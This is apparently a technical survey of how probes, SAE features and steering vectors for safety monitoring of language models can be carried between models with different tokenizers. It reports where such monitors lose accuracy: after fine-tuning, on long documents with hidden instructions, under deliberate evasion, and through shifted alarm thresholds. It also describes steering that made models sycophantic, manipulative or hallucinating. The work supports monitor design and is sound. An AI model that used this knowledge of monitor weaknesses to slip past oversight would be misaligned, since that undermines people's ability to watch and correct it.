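The six-digit experiment compares probes across models that differ only in their tokenizer, but those models can only add. Anyone who runs a monitor needs the same comparison on language models, with concepts such as harmful intent. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 suitable models with the same architecture, initialization and training data mix, each with a different tokenizer. Thirteen use tokenizers such as those of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and one reads raw bytes. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably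 Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) adds two smaller families, VISTA-130M and VISTA-350M. *TokEval* (2026) covers 46 tokenizer configurations at 1.27 billion parameters.

These projects evaluate tokenizers mainly by how well the resulting models perform. A study of features would train a native probe for the same concept on each model, using the same labelled texts, and compare the AUROCs. That would show whether the tokenizer affects how readable a concept is, without the differences in architecture and training data that confound a comparison between, say, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Testing whether an old probe can be carried over would also require mapping one model's activations to the other's.

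Even comparing these models can't completely isolate the tokenizer's effect. A model with longer tokens sees more text than one trained on the same number of shorter tokens, or takes fewer training steps if both train on the same text. A larger vocabulary also needs a larger embedding table. At VISTA-130M's width of 768, another 100,000 vocabulary entries add 77 million parameters to the input table alone, more than half the model's nominal size.

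The comparison also needs a baseline, because two models with the same tokenizer but different random seeds would not give identical results. *TokSuite* has only one model per tokenizer, so it can't provide this baseline. *TokEval* comes closer because it includes groups of tokenizers that differ only in a minor setting. If probes vary as much within such a group as between a Llama-style and a byte-level tokenizer, the tokenizer is not the main cause of the variation.

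The byte-level model is the most severe test in the collection. Each English letter is a separate token, so the model has to combine the embeddings of several letters to form a feature for a whole word. If a concept is as readable in this model as in the other 13, an ordinary change of vocabulary is unlikely to remove it.

A developer can also convert an existing model to bytes by replacing its input and output layers and training it further. Most of the weights start out the same, so a probe trained on the original model is more likely to work than it would be on a model trained from scratch. But further training alone can make the probe less accurate, so a fair test would include a second copy of the original model that receives the same amount of extra training while keeping its tokenizer.

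## Matching activations between models with different tokenizers

Reusing one model's probe on another, or finding out which features two models share, requires comparing the models' activations, unlike training a native probe on each. The comparison starts from pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same piece of text. If both models use the same tokenizer, activations at the same position can be paired, but with two tokenizers, position 12 may be the end of a word in one model and the middle of a different word in the other.

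### Growing windows until the text matches

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken paired the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of Qwen3-8B, and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with those of a version of Qwen3-8B from DeepSeek. Their program moves through both token sequences at once, skipping whitespace and special tokens. It decodes the next token on each side and compares the two strings. If they match, it pairs the two activations and moves on. If they don't, it adds another token to the side with the shorter string and compares again.

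In the paper's example, the year 1989 is one token for model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", for model B. The strings "1989" and "198" differ, so the program adds model B's next token, "9", to the shorter one. Both strings are now "1989", so the program pairs the activation at model A's only token with the activation at model B's "9".

The method keeps the last position of each window because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. When model B splits 1989 into "198" and "9", the text up to "198" fits any year from 1980 to 1989. By "9", the model has received all four digits and may have combined them. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that this happens, but Busigin and Pinter's experiments on split words support the idea. The models they studied usually assembled a word at its last piece within the first several layers, and the crosscoders described below read middle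 layers, which come later.

The program aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen and 991 for the other pair. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chats, 14 contained special characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows, box-drawing symbols or emoji, and six were at least partly in a language other than English. After a failure, the program keeps the pairs it has already found and drops the rest of the text. The loss is small but not random, so features for emoji or unusual symbols get somewhat fewer training examples. The success rate measures only whether the strings match, and the paired activations may still represent different things.

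### Other ways to pair positions

The word "probes" from the invented merge lists shows how the alternatives differ. Tokenizer A splits it into "pro" and "bes", and tokenizer B splits it into "prob" and "es".

| Rule | Pairs for "probes" | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Growing windows | "bes" with "es" | The activations at "pro" and "prob" |
| Identical tokens only | None | The whole word |
| First token that ends at the same character or later | "pro" with "prob", "bes" with "es" | Nothing, but "prob" contains a letter that "pro" lacks |
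| Average over the shared span | The mean of A's two activations with the mean of B's | The difference between a half-read word and a complete one |
| One vector per text | None for single words | Where in the text a property occurs |

The strict rule comes from distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. *SimpleOPD* (2026) leaves partly overlapping tokens unpaired because there is no unique way to divide one token's probability among several. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first cuts the text at every boundary the two tokenizers share, which produces essentially the same groups as growing windows. Its strict version then uses only the groups with one token on each side. If researchers fit a map between models only on identical tokens, they leave out the words that the tokenizers split differently, which are the most interesting cases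 for a study of tokenizer changes.

Copying and averaging work better for scores than for activations. *TITOK* (Jung and Kim, 2025) transfers a score for how useful each token is in training. It copies the score when one source token matches one target token, repeats it when one source token matches several target tokens, and averages the scores when several source tokens match one target token. The averaged score is still on the same scale, but averaging the activations at "198" and "9" in "1989" mixes a position where the year is incomplete with one where it is complete.

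*Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a method for passing internal states between models, re-encodes each token of one model with the other's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it keeps either the first or the longest. The two choices give identical alignments for more than 80% of sequences. For "1989", both keep "198" and drop the "9". *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) criticises this loss and keeps both token sequences whole, linking them by character position. A token in the receiving model can draw on a token from the sending model only if the sender's token ends at or before the point in the text where the receiver's token ends, so the receiver gets no information from text it hasn't reached.

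Using one vector per text avoids the pairing problem. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) averages over all positions to link two models of computer code. The main drawback is that this gives far fewer examples. In one experiment described below, 4,000 exam questions gave about 1.55 million token pairs. One vector per question would give only 4,000 pairs, and a linear map from activations of 4,096 numbers can usually fit that many pairs exactly without generalizing.

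### A linear map between two models

The simplest thing to learn from the pairs is a linear map with an offset, which researchers call a stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn one in each direction. If x is an activation in the old model and y the paired activation in the new one, they look for

y ≈ Px + p  and  x ≈ Qy + q

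by minimising

‖Px + p − y‖² + ‖Qy + q − x‖² + α(‖Q(Px + p) + q − x‖² + ‖P(Qy + q) + p − y‖²)

The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activation. The terms multiplied by α penalise any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

The stitching test runs the first layers of one model, maps their activations into a second model, and uses the second model's remaining layers to predict the next token. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, where lower is better. The small model alone scores 3.07 and the medium one 2.77, so the larger model's later layers could not make up for what the smaller model's early layers had not captured. Stitching Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Each pair shares a tokenizer, so these results include no errors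 from pairing tokens across different tokenizers.

A stitch can transfer a whole SAE from the old model to the new one. It maps the new activation y to Qy + q, the old encoder computes the sparse code z, the old decoder reconstructs an old activation, and P maps that back to the new model's space. Since every step except the encoder's activation function is linear, together they form a new SAE with encoder matrix EQ and dictionary PD. Transferring a direction that reads a feature therefore requires Q, the map from new to old, while transferring one that writes a feature requires P, the map from old to new. The offsets p and q change only the SAE's offsets, so Chen and colleagues omit them when transferring a single direction.

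The transferred SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Using them as a starting point still cut the computation needed to train a good SAE by 30 to 50%. Researchers also add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language, and these worked nearly as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others.

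### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and rebuilds both models' activations through a single sparse code. Without its offsets, it computes

z = TopK((E_A x + E_B y) / 2)

x̂ = D_A z  and  ŷ = D_B z

where TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. Feature i has one entry in z but two directions, column a_i of D_A in the first model and column b_i of D_B in the second. Nobody has to match features afterwards, because the shared index already does so. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million paired activations, half from web text and half from chats, with 131,072 features.

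The relative length of the two columns indicates which model a feature belongs to:

r_i = ‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

An r near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and an r of 1 means that only the first does. A standard crosscoder rarely produces values close to 1, because training favours features that help reconstruct both models' activations and so reduce two errors at once. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average r of 0.89.

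Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model, fixed the other model's column at zero for those features, and left the remaining 90% shared. They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, where one model's concept vectors were a random linear transformation of the other's. It found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts marked as exclusive.

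### Whether shared features mean the same thing

If feature i has the same meaning in both models, a crosscoder should be able to translate a steering vector. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three from Llama, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. For each vector v they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and computed

v′ = Σ w_i b_i / Σ w_i,  with w_i = cos(a_i, v)

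They then scaled v′ to the length of v and added it to Qwen's activations. The sycophantic vector made Qwen flattering, and the hallucinating vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

None of the three vectors was a copy of a feature, since the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. But the only evidence is example replies, with no success rates or comparison with vectors built from other shared features. The ten features behind the evil vector include ones for torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and almost any mixture of those would make a model sound evil. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these features have similar effects in both models than that the crosscoder translated the evil vector accurately.

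*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Its program grows four windows instead of two, and each model has its own encoder and decoder. In about half of the training steps, a single model determines the active features for all four, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. With only one model running, the dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

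When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, 59 of them on average were the same in all four models. A typical feature's strength had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs whose features were matched afterwards. Training encourages some of this agreement, because the loss rewards reconstructing each model's activation from another model's code.

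The feature labels are a more independent test because training did not use them. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a label picks out the texts that activate its feature, on a scale up to 1. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one or more of the models averaged 0.85 across all four. But only 17% of features had such a label, and the average includes the models where the label scored at least 0.9. The effects of features agreed less well than their meanings. Scores for how well a feature tracks the input and how strongly it influences the output correlated at only about 0.5 between models. This matters less for a monitor that only reads a feature than for an intervention that edits it.

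The most useful result for a developer is that the dictionary could be extended to a model released later. Ognev and colleagues froze it and trained only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture from Qwen3 and a much larger vocabulary. The extended SAE explained 97% as much variance as one trained separately on Qwen3.5-2B, and its features correlated with those of the original models as strongly as the original models' features correlated with one another. Labels from Qwen3 therefore have a reasonable chance of carrying over to Qwen3.5. The experiments used only English educational web text, one depth and small models.

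### Which layers to match

Most studies choose the layers in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layer of each model, and Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose activations correlated best with it. In October 2026, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide. They predict layer ℓ of the target model from all the layers x_j of the source model:

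ŷ_ℓ = F(Σ_j α_ℓj x_j)

For each target layer, the weights α_ℓj sum to 1 and depend on the prompt. All layers share F, a small network. The method uses only the final token of each prompt, so it needs no rule for pairing tokens between the models.

The map was trained for 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For models of similar size, the mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other test prompt 83% of the time, compared with 73% when each target layer used only the source layer at the same relative depth. The gain was largest for pairs from different families. The weights mostly matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. This pattern was less clear for Gemma.

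Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and a method that can mix them will often do so. The band therefore does not prove that the work of one layer is spread over several in the other model. For someone moving a monitor between models, the layer at the same relative depth is a sensible first guess, and several layers around it are worth trying.

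### Why output layers are different

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) seems less encouraging than these results. Gorbett and Jana mapped one model's final activations into another's space and used the second model's output head, which turns the last activation into token probabilities, to generate text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, text quality had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. Here are some of their pairs, scored out of 10 by two language models. Most of the larger models score between 6.5 and 7.1 on their own.

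| Source and target | Matching tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B | 93% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Apertus-8B | 67% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B to Mistral-Nemo | 67% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo to Gemma-3-27B | 24% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.8 |

The tokenizer is not the only factor. Mistral-Nemo and Apertus have almost identical vocabularies, yet a Qwen model could write through one and not the other. The smallest Llama failed despite a perfect vocabulary match. Among the larger models in the published table, every pair that shares fewer than a quarter of its tokens maps into Gemma 3 or Mistral-7B, so the correlation with token overlap may partly reflect other properties of those two models.

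It makes sense that the tokenizer matters at this point in the network, because the final activation has to select the next token from the model's own vocabulary. If the source model's next token is "1989" and the target model can only write "198", the map has to translate between two different predictions. A monitor for harmful intent doesn't need this translation. In the same study, a sentiment classifier trained on an embedding model built on Mistral-7B was 93.7% accurate on activations mapped from a Qwen embedding model, compared with 94.5% on activations from the model it was trained on. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote text through Mistral-7B, the quality score was 1.1.

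Gorbett and Jana also report that linear alignment exists only in the last one or two layers. When they fitted maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, accuracy on exam questions was zero. But by their description, they passed the mapped activations straight to the output head, skipping the target model's remaining layers. Even within a single model, applying the output head to middle-layer activations often fails to give sensible predictions. Chen and colleagues ran the remaining layers and got reasonable predictions from maps between middle layers, although only between models with the same tokenizer. The zero accuracy is therefore weak evidence against moving a probe between middle layers.

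### Features found in only one model

The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen did find a few features that match a difference in the models' behaviour. One feature, from the set reserved for Qwen, controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A translated version of the feature had almost no effect in Llama.

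Most of the reserved features are less convincing as differences between the models. Both models have reserved features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call potential alignment failures. A random sample of features with the highest possible exclusivity score includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen, but it's hard to believe that Llama has no concept of leap years or that Qwen has none of hiking trails.

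This is partly because the design reserves about 6,550 features for each model, and training fills most of them whether or not the models differ that much. Some of these features also depend on the random seed. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three runs with the same settings.

To compute the exclusivity score, Jiralerspong and Bricken translate a feature's direction with a stitch, steer both models and ask a language model how similar the effects are. Their formula adds the stitch's offset to the direction, whereas Chen and colleagues leave the offset out. If the code follows the formula, every translated feature is pulled towards the same vector and may seem more exclusive than it is. In three of the five examples they print, the translated feature makes Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the original features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer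 dialogue and legal language. Either the shared offset or a poorly fitting stitch could cause this.

Pairing can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature in model A fires on the first piece of a word, but the pairing program keeps only the activation from the last piece. The crosscoder never receives the feature's strongest activations, so it may find the counterpart in model B but miss the original in A. A researcher can check for this by training a native probe for the property on all token positions in the model that seems to lack it. If the probe works, the model has the information and the crosscoder missed it.

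The tokenizer is more likely to be why a feature is missing from one model when the feature responds to numbers, names or word fragments. The leap-year feature fires on numbers in calendar calculations, and Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits while Llama's groups up to three. Qwen may have a feature for a digit's role in a year that Llama represents differently. A researcher can test this by feeding Llama the same years digit by digit and checking whether a similar feature appears. For ordinary words, the researcher can repeat the comparison on words that both tokenizers keep whole. If the feature is still missing, differences in how the tokenizers split those words are not the reason.

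A claim that two models behave differently needs to be tested on their outputs, starting with the unedited models. If Qwen refuses questions that Llama answers, and steering the feature changes Qwen's refusals, the difference in behaviour is real, even if the feature is less exclusive to Qwen than the crosscoder suggested. If both models respond alike, as Llama and Qwen do when they refuse harmful requests, a safety feature that the crosscoder labels exclusive to one of them probably reflects two ways of representing the same thing.

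The pairing program also skips special tokens, so a crosscoder trained on its output is not trained on activations from the marker that closes the user's turn. If a monitor reads this marker, the researcher has to add the marker's activation pairs separately, which is easy because each user turn has exactly one such marker in both models.

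## Moving a probe to a model with a different tokenizer

A monitor that reads only the end of the prompt doesn't need token pairing. Each model produces one activation there, however many tokens came before it, so a researcher can pair activations sentence by sentence. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (November 2026), Alpman and Altun used this pairing to move probes between six language models. Their method requires a few hundred ordinary sentences and access to both models' activations, but no labels on the new model.

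Independently trained models do need a map between them, even when the dimensions match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos applied probes from Llama-3.1-8B directly to Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and activation dimension. The probes performed at chance.

### The procedure

1. Run the same unlabelled sentences through both models, each in its own chat template. Alpman and Altun use 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For sentence i, record the activation at the last position before the reply, about 60% of the way through the layers. Call it a_i in the old model and b_i in the new one.
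2. Subtract each model's average over the sentences, μ_A and μ_B.
3. Find the rotation R that minimises Σ‖R(a_i − μ_A) − (b_i − μ_B)‖².
4. Rotate the probe. If y is an activation in the new model, the score is (Rw)·(y − μ_B).
5. Set a new alarm threshold, using harmless prompts of the kind the monitor will receive.

Step 3 is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The researcher computes the matrix

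M = Σ (b_i − μ_B)(a_i − μ_A)ᵀ

and factors it as M = USVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and angles and S only stretches. Leaving out the stretching gives R = UVᵀ (which may include a reflection as well as a rotation).

Here is an invented example with four sentences and activations of two numbers.

| Sentence | Old model | New model | Old, centred | New, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (5, 5) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
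| 2 | (−1, 1) | (5, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (6, 3) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The averages are (1, 1) and (5, 3). M turns (1, 0) into (0, 8) and (0, 1) into (−2, 0). Setting the lengths 8 and 2 to 1 leaves a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). This turns the probe from the first section, w = (2, −1), into (1, 2).

The old probe gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5. If the same quarter turn relates the new model's activations to the old ones, the same prompt now has the activation (5.5, 3.5), or (0.5, 0.5) after centring. The rotated probe gives it the same score, 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The old probe with its old offset would give 11 − 3.5 − 1 = 6.5.

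The last position belongs to the chat template, so both models have processed the whole sentence by then. A probe that scores every token can't safely use the same rotation, because the fit included no activations from inside the text.

Real models often have activations with different numbers of dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal dimensions as a requirement of Procrustes alignment, but Alpman and Altun use a variant that preserves lengths and angles only within the directions that the sentences span. After centring, 600 sentences span at most 599 directions, and R discards any part of the probe outside them. Alpman and Altun estimate that this reduces the alignment between the moved probe and a native one by 11 to 30%, depending on the task.

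### Results on thirty pairs

The six models are Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two sizes of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Moving a probe from each model to each of the other five gives 30 directed pairs. The main probe is the difference of means, w = m₁ − m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations on the positive and negative training examples.

The table gives median AUROCs for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. The share retained compares the transferred probe with a native one of the same type.

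| What the probe detects | Native | Transferred | Above-chance share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

The 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo gave similar shares: 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%.

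The comparison overstates how well the method does on TruthfulQA, because a native logistic probe is better there than the native difference of means used as the baseline. Measured against the logistic probe, the transferred probe retains 74%. The maths result is also weaker than it looks, because the native probe is mediocre and the test set has only 108 problems.

The rotated probe can have a high AUROC and still point in a different direction from the native one. On the maths problems, their cosine similarity was only about 0.13. Many directions can detect the same property. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two detectors in Gemma 2 2B for questions about invented places and people. Both separated invented from real almost perfectly, although the cosine similarity between them was 0.11. Testing two probes is therefore a better way to compare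 them than measuring the angle between them.

Probes trained on short prompts do poorly on long documents, whether or not they have been transferred. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, transferred probes reached 0.72 to 0.76, and native probes reached 0.77. Deliberate evasion lowers accuracy further.

### Properties of the input and behaviour of the model

Unlike the harmfulness of a request, sycophancy depends on which model receives the prompt. Alpman and Altun tested how well sycophancy probes transfer, labelling a prompt positive if the target model changed its answer to match the user's stated opinion. AUROC fell from 0.82 for native logistic probes to 0.62 for transferred ones, and from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes.

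Part of this loss comes from disagreement between the models, not from the rotation. On average, two models gave the same label to only 78% of the prompts, so even a perfect copy of the old probe would predict the old model's behaviour rather than the new one's. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the probe on the old model's activations and tested how well its scores predicted the new model's labels. For logistic probes, the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.70 in this test, and to 0.62 when they moved the probe to the new model. Disagreement therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the loss. For the difference of means, it accounts for about a third, but for almost all of the loss on a narrower set of prompts where the models agreed less often. These proportions are rough because the test covers only 32 claims and four models.

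Some behaviour does transfer. Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map by describing each activation x through its angles to a shared set of reference texts:

r_k = arccos( x·a_k / (‖x‖ ‖a_k‖) )

where a_k is the same model's activation for reference text k. (They first join the activations of all layers into one long vector.) The list r has one entry per text in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists runs on another's. It predicted which option another model would choose in a multiple-choice question with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and whether another model's solution to a maths problem would turn out correct with 0.78, against 0.82 for native probes of the same kind.

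However, the maths probe fell to about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, although probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79. A probe that works well on several models may therefore fail on the next one, and detecting the failure requires labelled examples from that model.

### Why the difference of means transfers better

On the old model, a logistic probe is often a better detector than the difference of means. After both were moved to the new model, they tied on harmful requests, and the logistic probe did worse on the other three tasks: 0.91 against 0.97 on XSTest, 0.70 against 0.78 on maths and 0.80 against 0.82 on TruthfulQA.

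Alpman and Altun studied the difference with a family of probes that runs from one type to the other:

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γsI]⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, s is the average variance per coordinate, and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1 the probe is the difference of means, up to scale. Near γ = 0 the probe divides by the variance, which gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary within a class. Weakly regularised logistic regression behaves similarly.

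An invented example shows the risk. Let the class averages differ by 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within each class. The difference of means is (2, 0.2). Dividing by the variances, 4 and 0.01, gives (0.5, 20), so this probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. Now suppose the map carries the first coordinate over exactly but sends the second to a direction that varies just as much and has no relation to the property. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROCs are:

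| Probe | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by variance, (0.5, 20) | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Difference of means, (2, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Low-variance directions do match less well between real models, in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. They are also hard to estimate. Two probes trained with γ = 0.3 on the same model, using separate halves of the same data, had a cosine below 0.2 on every task. For the difference of means, the cosine was between 0.78 and 0.97.

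More training data can make a transferred probe worse. On TruthfulQA with γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 training examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62, as the probe fit details specific to the old model. Similarly, tuning a logistic probe for accuracy on the old model tends to select too little regularisation for transfer.

The difference of means isn't always a usable probe, though. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their best probes lay near the middle of the family, around γ = 0.5, and retained 81 to 91% of the above-chance signal. In Gemma 3, the difference of means scored only about 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment before any move, and between 0.52 and 0.58 after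 being moved to the other two models. Its performance in the old model had a correlation of 0.98 with its performance in the new one, driven largely by Gemma. Anyone who still has some labelled data for the old model should check the difference of means there before moving it.

### Why a better fit can make a worse map

A rotation can't stretch vectors, so it predicts the new model's activations less accurately than an unrestricted linear map would. Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and with several nonlinear maps. With 20,000 sentences, the cosine between predicted and actual activations was 0.80 for ridge and 0.65 for the rotation, but the transferred probes averaged 0.87 with ridge and 0.89 with the rotation over the four tasks. A neural network trained from scratch predicted the activations almost as well as ridge, and the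 probes averaged 0.85 with it.

Ridge loses accuracy because its penalty shrinks coefficients most in weak directions. In a direction where the sentences have total squared size v, a penalty of λ multiplies the true coefficient by v/(v + λ). With λ = 10, the coefficient keeps 91% of its size in a strong direction with v = 100 and 9% in a weak one with v = 1. Shrinking the weak direction adds little prediction error because that direction contributes little to the activations. But it turns a probe that weights both directions equally, (1, 1), into (0.91, 0.09), which is 39 degrees off.

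In the real data, ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of directions about seven times as much as the strongest quarter. The strongest quarter accounted for 97% of the variance of the SQuAD sentences, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the maths probe lay outside it.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found the same pattern when mapping between models trained on different languages. Unrestricted maps had lower error, but a rotation was better at retrieving the matching sentence, which the study attributes to the fact that rotations preserve angles. Sadeghi and Becker found less of an advantage. With maps fitted on 12,800 texts, rotation and ridge did about equally well in 10 of 12 cases, and rotation was clearly worse at moving sentiment probes into Gemma 3. Rotation is a good default, but its advantage is small enough that other details of the setup can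 reverse it.

A rotation also prevents the mistake of using the map in the wrong direction, which is easy to make with other maps. Moving a probe, like moving an SAE encoder, requires the map from the new model to the old one, but for a rotation, the map in either direction gives the same vector. When Sadeghi and Becker deliberately used the wrong ridge map, probes moved into Gemma 3 retained less than a fifth of their signal.

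The choice of sentences can matter more than their number. Going from 600 to 20,000 SQuAD sentences raised the four-task average by only about 0.01. Replacing the 600 with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages left that average almost unchanged. But it improved a difference-of-means detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a prompt) from 0.78 to 0.89 on prompts from another source. Using unlabelled prompts from the monitored task raised the four-task average from 0.88 to 0.90, mostly because of gains on TruthfulQA, where the prompts shared a template with the test.

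In Alpman and Altun's tests, logistic probes scored 0.71 with Bakker and Louizos's angle method and 0.82 with the rotation. Some of that gap may come from the choice of reference texts. Alpman and Altun took theirs from SQuAD, while Bakker and Louizos draw theirs from the monitored task's own training data and report weaker transfer when the references lie far from the prompts.

### Whether a shared tokenizer helps

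Alpman and Altun don't compare pairs that share a tokenizer with pairs that don't, and their design provides little data for that comparison. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 have different vocabularies, so the only pairs likely to share one are the two directions between the Gemma 4 models. Those models also have the same developer and probably much the same training data, so if probes transferred better between them, the tokenizer might not be the reason.

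The study doesn't report probe accuracy for individual pairs. For the first 12, it does report the rank correlation between a direction's variance and how well that direction matches. For harmful requests, this correlation was 0.58 and 0.62 in the two Gemma pairs and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the other ten, so the Gemma pairs don't stand out. This is weak evidence, because a pair can have a high correlation and still transfer probes badly.

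It is safer to conclude that a different tokenizer does not prevent transfer, since nearly all of the 30 pairs had different tokenizers and most of the signal survived. Sadeghi and Becker also use three models with different tokenizers, and they read the last token of the raw text, without a chat template to give every prompt the same ending. The tokenizer may still account for some of the loss. Repeating the experiment on TokSuite's models, which differ only in their tokenizer, would show how much.

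### Successors that keep the tokenizer

For comparison, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied successors that receive the same tokens as their base models. Each of the four base models had two successors: a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training on text from its R1 model (distillation), and the original developer's chat model. Tsatsos trained a logistic probe for unsafe requests on each base model and applied it to the successors unchanged, without a map.

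The table gives the AUROC on XSTest, the change in each successor, and the angle between the two models' differences of means.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled successor | Chat successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (34.9°) | −0.006 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35.1°) | +0.017 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31.2°) | +0.027 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (30.5°) | +0.006 (17.1°) |

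On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

A 30-degree error in a probe's direction reduces its performance only slightly. If the classes are round clouds and the probe is off by an angle θ, it keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30 degrees. A probe that would otherwise reach 0.93 then reaches about 0.90. The distilled models lost less, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, rotated by similar amounts.

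The contrast with the Llama probes that failed on Mistral doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because a successor also inherits its base model's weights. Not all updates turn out this well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often made old monitors unreliable, while storing the weights at lower precision mostly did not. The signal was usually still present, and only its direction had changed. Realigning the activations without labels sometimes repaired the monitor. Tsatsos also fed every model raw text, whereas a chat model normally receives the prompt inside a template, which changes the input even when the tokenizer stays the same.

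### Setting the threshold again

Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as on the base models. But at the same threshold, they flagged 38 to 68% of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29 to 42% on the base models.

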